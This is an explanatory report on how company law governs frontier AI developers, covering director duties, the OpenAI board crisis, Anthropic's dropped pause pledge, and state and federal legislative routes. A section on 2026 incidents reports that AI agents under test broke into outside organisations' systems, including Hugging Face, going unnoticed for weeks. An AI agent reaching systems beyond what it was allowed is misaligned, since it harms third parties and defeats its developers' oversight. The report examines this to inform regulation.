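# Laws on the Internal Governance of Frontier AI Developers: Director Duties, Board Independence and Safety Disclosure

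## How AI developers are governed under company law

Most AI legislation regulates AI systems or what people do with them. A smaller and newer group of laws and proposals regulates the companies that build the systems, covering who sits on the board, whose interests the directors must serve, what the company must publish and who checks it. These rules supplement ordinary company law, which in the United States is mostly state law and, for startups, mostly Delaware law.

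Frontier developers are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Department of Technology. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The California Business and Professions Code defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten.

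### Stockholders, directors and officers

Company law settles who decides whether an AI developer releases a model. Suppose a developer has just finished training a model, and its own testers report that it would give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The engineers have a partial fix, but a rival is about to launch and the chief executive wants to release the model next week.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Stockholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, with or without cause. Stockholders cannot order or stop the release because, as Open Casebook explains, only the board has the authority to run the business, and every other state has an equivalent rule. Officers, such as the chief executive, hold their posts on terms set by the bylaws or the board,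 and they make the daily decisions. In the example, the chief executive would probably decide on the release unless the board had reserved such decisions for itself. The Delaware statute does not list the launch of a dangerous product among the matters that must go to the directors.

The statute also sets few requirements for the board as a whole. One director is enough, and no director has to be independent of management or investors. The company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) can let one class of stock elect particular directors and can give some directors more votes than others. The statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so it matters a great deal who writes the memo on the pathogen tests and whether the board sees the testers' own version.

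A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board had the right to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave within days. By November 22, Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

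### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, but not to people outside the company, including anyone a released model might hurt.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them. Courts find a breach only when directors are grossly negligent, meaning that they depart drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide that law firms and corporate service providers wrote for the State of Delaware. Directors would be at some risk if they approved a model's release on a ten-minute call without asking for the testers' report, but fairly safe if they read the report, questioned the testers and still approved the release.

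The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. A director breaches it by steering a computing contract, on terms bad for the corporation, to a data-centre firm he owns. More importantly here, the duty also forbids directors from having the corporation break the law to make money. If a statute banned a model's release, a board could not lawfully approve it on the ground that the fine would cost less than the delay. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up compliance policies and monitor whether management follows them, and the oversight duty derives from this requirement.

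The business judgment rule is the presumption that courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest among the majority of them, even if it turns out badly. The rule protects directors against their stockholders if they release a model after proper study and people die, and also if they hold the model back for six months and lose the market. Delaware law therefore does not force a company to release a model, but leaves the choice to the board and whatever pressures act on it.

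Exculpation removes most of the remaining threat of damages. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets a charter free directors and officers from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. With such a clause, the directors on the ten-minute call would pay nothing, even if a court thought them grossly negligent. Officers get less protection because the clause cannot cover claims brought by the corporation or by a stockholder on its behalf (a derivative suit). A chief executive who was grossly careless with the test results would therefore still be exposed to the company's own claim.

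A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its general counsel in 2024, Brian Israel, told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety before profit, and he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did not. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is consistent with his account. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is $2 billion of stock. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares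 or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

All of these rules come from the state of incorporation, and that is the effect of the internal affairs doctrine: the law of that state governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders, wherever the company works. The standard example is a startup called Examen, which had its headquarters in Sacramento and its charter in Delaware. One investor, VantagePoint, held 83% of its preferred stock and none of its common stock, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery, and objected to a merger that the board had approved. A California statute claimed to govern companies like Examen whose main ties were to California. Under it the preferred stockholders would have voted separately and could have blocked the deal; under Delaware law all stockholders voted together and the deal would probably pass, as Delaware Litigation (2005),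 a legal blog, explained. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with Delaware law, in an opinion by Justice Holland (2005), *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.*

The case matters for AI because many developers, like Examen, have offices in California and charters in Delaware. Besides mergers, the California statute purported to govern the annual election of directors and their standard of care, as the law firm Simpson Thacher noted. A statute on AI governance might address the same subjects. The ruling's reach outside Delaware is less certain, and a commentator on JD Supra doubted that California's courts would follow it. The doctrine also covers only relations inside the corporation, so it does not stop California from banning an unsafe product or requiring a developer to publish its safety procedures.

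### The ordinary board

Venture-backed startups are governed by these rules and by a set of contracts. Venture capital firms buy preferred stock, which is shares with negotiated privileges, and usually get board seats with it. The National Venture Capital Association publishes model documents for such deals, so the terms are similar across companies. A typical early board has two founders and one investor. After a few more rounds of financing, it may have two founders, two investors and one independent director whom both sides accept. Delaware law does not require companies to issue preferred stock or to give board seats to founders, investors or independent directors.

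Fan and Nguyen give cases that show how board seats and control depend on how much investors put in. At FairX, a futures exchange, the venture firm Hyde Park held about 15% of the equity and one of three board seats. When Coinbase offered to buy the company, Hyde Park's director opposed the sale, but the two founders on the board outvoted that director. At nCino, which makes software for banks, Insight Partners invested $29 million in 2015 and received the right to appoint one director. By 2018 it held more than half the shares. When a cloud-security startup ran short of money, the new investors who rescued it took 60% of the votes and control of the board, while the stake of its largest early backer fell from 32% to 14%.

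None of these boards had a seat for people outside the company whom its decisions might harm, and there was no particular reason to expect one. If the same kind of board had to decide whether to launch a model capable of helping someone create a pathogen, most of its members would be people whose wealth depends on the launch. Directors owe their duties to the whole corporation and its stockholders, regardless of who elects them. TIME reported that this holds even for the directors elected by Anthropic's outside trust, and Israel gave it as a reason why an upheaval like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. A statute that changes who elects the directors therefore does not by itself change their duties.

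Listing on a stock exchange affects the makeup of a company's board more than its directors' duties. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. Federal securities law also requires them to publish regular reports. A company in which one holder has more than half the votes is exempt from the majority requirement but not the audit committee requirement. This exemption applies to Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Some frontier developers are part of listed groups. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet, whose directors would hear about a dangerous model while also overseeing a very large advertising business. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew with private funding and added their own structures to the usual startup model.

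### Product rules, liability rules and governance rules

Legislators worried about the release in the example can regulate the product, what the company pays for harm, or how it makes decisions.

A product rule bans a model's release or attaches conditions to it. For example, it might bar the sale of any model that gives a novice more than a set amount of help with pathogens until the developer has fixed the problem. An official or a court applies the test, whatever the board thinks of the risk. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an advocacy group, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the United States already has a kind of product rule, but no published test. A test is hard to write because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, experts still disagree about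 which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They also point out that a law that applies only once a developer finds such a property gives the developer a reason not to look.

Under a liability rule, a company may release a model but must pay if harm follows. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was partly a liability rule. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages when a failure of care caused such harm. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. But the corporation pays those damages, and the business judgment rule and exculpation make it difficult for stockholders to recover the money from the directors who made the decision. A company also cannot pay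 more than it has, and the damage from a pandemic could exceed that amount.

A governance rule leaves the decision inside the company but sets who makes it, on what information and for whose benefit. It might require that the full board vote on the release, that the directors receive the testers' report unedited, and that they weigh the risk to the public alongside the return to stockholders. SB 53 contains a modest version of such a rule, requiring large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The California code defines this framework as the documented technical and organisational protocols the developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency.

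The best argument for governance rules is that some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a developer that guards an algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign adversary, one that fails to vet a new hire who then sabotages its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal check. A rule about the properties of models would not cover any of these. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not become more dangerous after shipping. The obvious weakness is that a governance rule cannot by itself stop the release of a dangerous model, because a well-informed board that has followed every required step can still approve it.

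The three kinds can also be combined. SB 1047 would have required both safety plans and care, and any product rule also affects directors through the duty of loyalty, since they may not profit by breaking it. A rule's content is also distinct from its trigger. SB 53 applies to a company based on the computing power behind a model and the company's revenue, but it requires company procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company too, for instance on spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini have matched much larger ones while probably staying under the computing threshold.

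### The levers of a governance statute

A governance statute can change Delaware's defaults in several ways. It can extend directors' duties to the people a release might hurt. It can regulate the composition of the board, where Delaware law requires only one director, with no particular qualifications; Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. It can also reassign control rights, such as the power to elect directors or veto a launch, which in a startup normally go to founders and investors. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, goes further, suggesting a federal charter for frontier developers, with a single authority such as Congress approving each company's structure.

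A Delaware public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its stockholders, whereas California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Audits check whether such disclosures are true. Ball and Ramakrishnan list, without endorsing them, independent safety auditors for decisions that a developer's own protocols mark as risky, and a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

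Default company law is weakest on enforcement, because almost no one except stockholders can hold a Delaware director to his duties. Someone injured by a released model might sue the company over the injury, but could not sue over the directors' failure to consider the release carefully. A statute can let an attorney general or a regulator enforce directors' duties, protect a tester who reports that the board never saw the test results, and penalize the company or the people who ran it.

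## Identifying the failure the law should correct

The drafter of a governance statute has to decide first what goes wrong without the law, because the statute can only fix the fault it is aimed at. If an AI developer's directors never hear about a dangerous test result, widening their duties will do little. Better reports will also do little if the directors already hear about such results but cannot overrule the chief executive.

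One possible failure is that companies harm people whose interests directors do not serve. A decision would prove this if directors knew it posed a serious risk to outsiders, expected the company to gain and went ahead. An injury to an outsider would not prove it, because accidents can also happen under a careful board. Another possible failure is that directors know too little. Comparing board minutes with internal messages would show whether executives or staff knew something important that the board did not.

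A board might also be well informed but powerless, because founders, staff or investors can undo its decisions. A board that acted on what it knew and then had to reverse its decision would be evidence of this. Finally, a company may voluntarily promise to hold back if a danger appears, then withdraw the promise under competitive pressure because its rivals have not made one. The timing of the withdrawal and the company's stated reasons would show this. Outsiders rarely see board minutes, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, company statements and the press.

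### OpenAI, November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business. The board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI (2023) described as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors who held no equity, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

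On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. It said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Fan and Nguyen, Brockman had not been at the meeting, and he quit the same day. By Saturday, the press was reporting that the board wanted both men back, under pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday, however, Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati.

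On Monday, November 20, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. The same day, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. They also called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, a higher count than Fan and Nguyen's.

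Late on November 21 OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when it also added three directors with experience of running large organisations.

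The episode is the clearest evidence that a board can lack power. A majority of the directors were independent and held no equity, and the board had a duty to humanity at large. Reformers often ask for these features, but they did not prevent the board's decision from being reversed.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and that the dispute arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns over product safety or the pace of development. If so, the dismissal may have been a mistake that the staff corrected, and a law preventing its reversal would have left the mistake in place. However,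 Taylor and Summers, who had replaced the old directors, oversaw the review, which weakens it as evidence.

Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the other diagnosis, that the directors knew too little. Musk, an early funder who now owns a rival developer, alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and growing doubts about whether they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026).

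Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released one model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Their paid expert, the law professor David Schizer, testified that if this were true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Much of this testimony came from people who had fallen out with Altman, but the complaint about his candour predates the lawsuit, because the board published it on the day it dismissed him.

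The board's lack of information and power made each other worse. Directors who depend on the chief executive for their knowledge of the company have few options once they stop trusting him, the most drastic being dismissal. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors apparently did not learn during that year how their own staff would react to the dismissal.

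### The amoral drift argument

OpenAI had designed its board to withstand investors, but the board lost mainly to employees and a supplier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, tries to explain why.

The argument starts with a theory of listed companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Imagine a company that gives up some profit to avoid polluting a river. A bidder offers its stockholders a premium, which it can afford because it plans to pollute. Many stockholders may dislike the plan, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it and accepts the offer. Directors who foresee such a bid start polluting first, to keep control. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise stockholder value, so the company may drift toward polluting even without a bidder. Hart and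 Zingales suggest remedies such as shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation, all of which take power away from ordinary stockholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar remedies but, according to the chapter, guarded against the wrong people. A startup has little cash, and banks hesitate to lend to it, so it pays engineers and sometimes suppliers partly in equity. These recipients, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", then want profit as much as any stockholder does, and unlike ordinary stockholders, they can cripple the company by leaving.

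A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering writing the equity down to zero. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. Once the employees and Microsoft had both backed Altman, the board could either give way or keep control of a company with almost no staff.

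If this is right, a statute that only shields directors from stockholders would not have helped OpenAI's board. The chapter instead considers changing how companies pay people. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals. But whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay, and a three-year award is too short for a danger that may take decades to appear. A company could also raise cash by selling bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social goals, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers, but few investors would want the bonds. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think the risks are serious not to leave them to private arrangements.

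The argument rests on OpenAI and Anthropic, and only OpenAI had been through a confrontation. The chapter "can only speculate" that OpenAI's board misjudged the power of employees and Microsoft. The employees' motives are uncertain too. They may have signed their letter to protect their equity, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board incompetent, as the letter said. At Anthropic, drift was still a prediction. The mechanism also needs a private company that is short of cash, depends on scarce engineers and runs on another company's computers. It fits Google DeepMind badly, because DeepMind's parent is a rich listed company with its own data centres. Employees with enough leverage to force a company towards profit could also force it towards caution.

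### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The original text said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

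Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

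This is good evidence that competition erodes voluntary commitments, because the company gave competition as a reason. These accounts contain no sign that the directors were ignorant or overruled. Employees or a supplier did not visibly force the change either, so the case fits the general prediction of drift better than it fits the chapter's explanation.

The decision can also be defended on the grounds that if the most cautious developer stops, less cautious ones take the lead. To meet that objection, a statute would have to bind the rivals too. Requiring each company to follow its own published policy would not be enough if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became burdensome. The problem already extends to legislation. GovAI notes that such policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

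By September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers were saying in public that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts this account and adds that investors also press companies not to slow down. It cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with commitments lasting years. The companies may be right that they cannot stop alone, but the claim also gives them a convenient excuse for continuing.

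### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three such incidents, and later a fourth.

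OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI took about another week to realise its own agent was responsible, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

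Very little is public about what the directors of either company knew or did. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", a committee of the board. By this account, some directors were involved in the investigation afterwards, but it is unclear whether they had approved the testing arrangements, heard about the traffic in May or ordered any changes in July.

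The incidents therefore support the information diagnosis, but they need different remedies. Toner and McCauley described a board that management did not keep informed, and a right to unedited reports would help with that. In May 2026 the engineers themselves did not understand what they had seen, so even an honest report would not have alerted the board to the problem. Better monitoring and independent tests of the company's controls would have been more likely to catch it.

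The evidence that directors knowingly accept danger to outsiders is weaker. OpenAI's directors owed no fiduciary duty to Hugging Face, an outsider, but nothing public shows that they weighed the danger to other companies and accepted it. For AI developers, this failure is so far mainly an inference from how company law works, and the best examples come from other industries.

### The case for regulating from outside

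Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that society must rely mainly on outside regulation to prevent corporate harm. He cites harmful products that companies have sold for profit, including tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. Corporate law scholars often say that stockholders profit only after the company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. Strine calls this nonsense, because companies pay out profits for years and their stockholders often recover their whole investment and more, while society never gets full compensation for the damage.

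He expects AI to go the same way if the law allows it, because institutional investors press for quick returns and managers who resist them may lose their jobs. He compares this to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. More conscientious directors would face the same pressure, so on this view a legislature should start with outside regulation of the companies.

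Strine leans towards strict liability, at least initially. A corporation whose use of AI harmed someone would have to pay even if it had not been careless. The victim would not have to prove that the AI had behaved unreasonably, and the company could not plead that it did not understand its own technology. Later, the law might allow a defence for companies that could show, with reliable evidence, that their AI was safer than human decision-making alone. Liability would also pass up the chain of ownership until it reached an entity with enough money to pay and people in charge of it. If the entity at the top could not pay, its individual investors would have to. A developer could then not avoid liability by putting its riskiest system in an empty subsidiary.

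The Hugging Face break-in shows the appeal of this approach. A court could make OpenAI pay without asking who its directors were, what they had read or whether they could control Altman. The directors would have a financial reason to fix their own reporting lines, and they know the company better than a legislature does. A governance statute, by contrast, requires legislators to guess which arrangements make a company careful, and a reckless company can comply with all of them. If the problem is that outsiders bear the cost, making the company pay it is a more direct remedy.

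Licensing lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to banking, where supervisors work inside the banks, are paid by the state or through a levy, and can do anything from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence. A similar supervisor for AI could stop a training run or a release regardless of the board's view. It could also hold every developer in the country to the same conditions, so that complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to a domestic rival. This addresses the competition problem far better than a rule about one company's board. However, supervisors sometimes fail to act. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

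### What governance rules add

Even with liability and licensing, the people making decisions would need to understand the danger. Strine's example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had hedged its risky trades through separate entities funded almost entirely with its own stock, so if the stock price fell, the protection would disappear just when the company needed it. Most of the directors were respectable people who apparently didn't understand this. They needed someone to explain the hedge more than they needed a bigger penalty, because they already had reason to care whether Enron survived.

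Strine therefore wants boards to have a committee responsible for legal compliance and for protecting the people affected by the company's core business. He argues that audit committees already have enough to do with the accounts. He also thinks corporate governance rules have put directors' independence ahead of their knowledge of the industry. His advice mostly concerns companies that use AI, such as banks that screen loans with it, but the directors of a company that builds AI have even more to understand.

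Governance rules can also cover work that a licensing requirement does not. A licence required only for release would not have applied to OpenAI's July tests, which involved an unreleased model. A supervisor with authority over testing could have stepped in, but only after someone had recognised the problem. A statute can require the company to look for such problems, report its findings to named people and keep a record. That record would help a court or a supervisor establish who knew what. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask companies to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system, since an order from outside is of little use if nobody inside the company can carry it out.

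Governance laws mostly play a supporting role. A governance statute on its own makes most sense where legislators cannot agree on liability or licensing, and even then it should target failures that changes inside the company can affect.

| Failure | Governance lever | Where the lever falls short | Outside rule that reaches further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders whom directors do not serve | Duties towards people at risk, which a public official can enforce | Directors may weigh the harm and still go ahead | Strict liability |
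| Directors lack information | Unedited reports from testers, a board safety committee, internal audit and protection for whistleblowers | Nobody can report what the company has failed to notice | A supervisor with access to staff and records |
| Directors lack power over founders, staff or investors | Control rights fixed by law, such as a board veto over releases | Staff can still leave, suppliers can withdraw, and the law protects bad decisions along with good ones | A stop order that binds the company whoever controls it |
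| Companies drop voluntary commitments under competition | A duty on all large developers to keep a published safety framework, with limits on weakening it | Each developer still writes its own promises, and foreign rivals may escape the law | Common licence conditions, backed by international agreement |

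## Choosing the legislature and the legal instrument

Delaware, California and Congress could each pass a law requiring the directors of an AI developer to weigh public safety before they release a model. Even with identical wording, the laws would not be equally strong. A company could escape Delaware's law by reincorporating in another state, if its board and stockholders agreed. It could challenge California's law without moving, by arguing that only Delaware may regulate its directors. Neither response would work against a federal law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

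Legislators could also work through securities law, or make AI developers hold a federal charter.

| Route | Whom it reaches | How a company could escape | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation law of the state of incorporation | Every company with a charter from that state, wherever it works | Move the charter to another state | Stockholders, or the state's attorney general if the statute allows it |
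| Regulatory statute in a state where the developer operates | Companies that do business there, wherever they have their charters | Challenge the law in court or, at a high price, leave the state's market | The state's attorney general or an agency |
| Federal securities law and listing rules | Listed companies and some large private ones | Stay private with few stockholders of record | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the exchanges and investors who sue |
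| Federal AI statute | Developers above a size threshold that operate in US commerce | Stay below the threshold | A federal department, the US Attorney General and any states that Congress lets in |
| Federal charter | Companies that Congress forbids to operate without one | Move the work that needs a charter abroad or into a smaller firm | The chartering agency, which can revoke the charter |

### Delaware and the price of leaving

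OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all chartered in Delaware, so one amendment to the state's corporation law could cover all three. This would avoid the objection that Delaware was regulating another state's companies.

The US Supreme Court confirmed this power in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987). Indiana had tried to protect its companies from hostile takeovers by passing a law that stopped a bidder who bought a large block of shares from voting them unless the other stockholders agreed. Dynamics, which wanted control of CTS, argued that the law burdened interstate commerce because most bidders came from other states. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that no company faces conflicting rules if each state sets voting rights only for the corporations it has created.

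But companies can choose a different home state, and leaving Delaware is fairly easy. Since 2022 a Delaware corporation has needed only its board's approval and a majority of its voting shares to convert into a corporation of another state. The charter may also give venture investors a separate veto. Stockholders in a private company may demand that it buy them out at a value set by a court, and lawyers must check the company's contracts for clauses that the move would trigger. These are small obstacles for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless a large investor objects. Tax hardly affects the decision, because Delaware caps its annual franchise tax at $250,000 even for the largest listed companies.

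Nevada and Texas both offer directors more protection. In Nevada, directors and officers owe damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, even without a charter clause to that effect. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block derivative suits by stockholders who own less than a set share of the stock. That threshold can be as high as 3%, which is $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion.

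Tesla moved to Texas in June 2024, five months after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion. Musk had already set up xAI, his AI company, in Nevada. When the travel website TripAdvisor decided to move to Nevada, stockholders sued, arguing that its controlling stockholder would gain from Nevada's weaker liability rules. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protected the decision, because protection against lawsuits that nobody had yet brought was too speculative a benefit.

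Most large companies have stayed in Delaware, and those that left often had a founder or controlling stockholder who wanted to go. Their departures still influenced the legislature, which in March 2025 made it harder for stockholders to challenge deals with controlling stockholders and narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. A legislature that had just loosened its rules to keep companies would be unlikely to impose strict new duties.

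A duty aimed only at frontier developers would affect perhaps ten companies, which together pay Delaware at most $2.5 million a year in franchise tax. The state could afford to lose that, but incorporation supplies about a quarter of its revenue, so legislators would worry more that companies in other industries might expect similar duties and reincorporate elsewhere. The developers that most disliked the duty would be the most likely to leave, so the law might bind only those that would have been careful anyway.

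### California and the internal affairs doctrine

A developer that moved its charter to Nevada would probably keep its offices, engineers and many of its customers in California. California therefore has leverage over the company that Delaware lacks, but the internal affairs doctrine limits how California can use it.

Section 2115 of the California Corporations Code, the statute in the *Examen* case, applies some of California's internal governance rules to companies incorporated elsewhere. It covers a company only if more than half of its business, measured by property, payroll and sales, is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. Companies listed on the main exchanges are exempt. The section would be a poor model for an AI law because a developer that sells worldwide or has large investors outside California could fail one of these tests.

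Courts have also disagreed about whether the section is valid. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California appeals court made a Utah corporation follow California's rule on cumulative voting, which lets small stockholders concentrate their votes on one board candidate. The Delaware Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Examen* and held that the US Constitution supported its position.

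The result may therefore depend on which court hears the case, and companies can often choose the court in advance. A Delaware charter can require stockholders to bring internal claims in Delaware. In *EpicentRx v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the lack of juries in Delaware's Court of Chancery does not by itself make such a clause unenforceable. But the clause does not bind California's attorney general, so a California rule on directors would have a better chance if the state enforced it itself.

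California's board diversity laws nearly led to a direct test of the internal affairs doctrine. SB 826, passed in 2018, required listed companies with head offices in California to have women on their boards, even if the companies were chartered in other states. AB 979, passed in 2020, added a similar rule for directors from underrepresented communities. Critics raised the internal affairs doctrine from the start, but state trial judges struck down both laws in 2022 under the equal protection clause of California's constitution, and a federal judge later ruled against AB 979 on similar grounds. The rulings left the internal affairs question open. Many companies had added women to their boards by then, so a legally doubtful rule can still change behaviour while the courts consider it.

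### Why rules on conduct are safer than rules on duties

Suppose California wrote two laws for the release described earlier, in which testers report that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The first would impose a duty on the directors of any developer headquartered in California to the people a release might injure. The second would forbid a developer to offer a model in California until it had tested the model for this danger, recorded the results and given them to a named officer.

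The law on directors would clash with Delaware's because it would extend directors' duties to people whose interests may conflict with the stockholders'. If Texas then required the directors of any company with a Texan data centre to put stockholders first, one board would face three sets of duties in a single vote, which the reasoning in *CTS* is meant to prevent.

The testing law creates no such conflict because it governs what the company does to outsiders, applies equally to Nevada and Delaware companies, and contradicts no Delaware rule. The duty of loyalty even helps to enforce it, as it does with any product rule.

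Protection for people who raise concerns also has a good chance of surviving. Alexander Lidow, chief executive of International Rectifier, a Delaware corporation based in California, claimed that the board had forced him out for complaining about possible wrongdoing. In 2012 a California appeals court let him sue under California law. Choosing a chief executive is normally an internal matter, but the court thought that punishing someone for such a complaint also affected the public.

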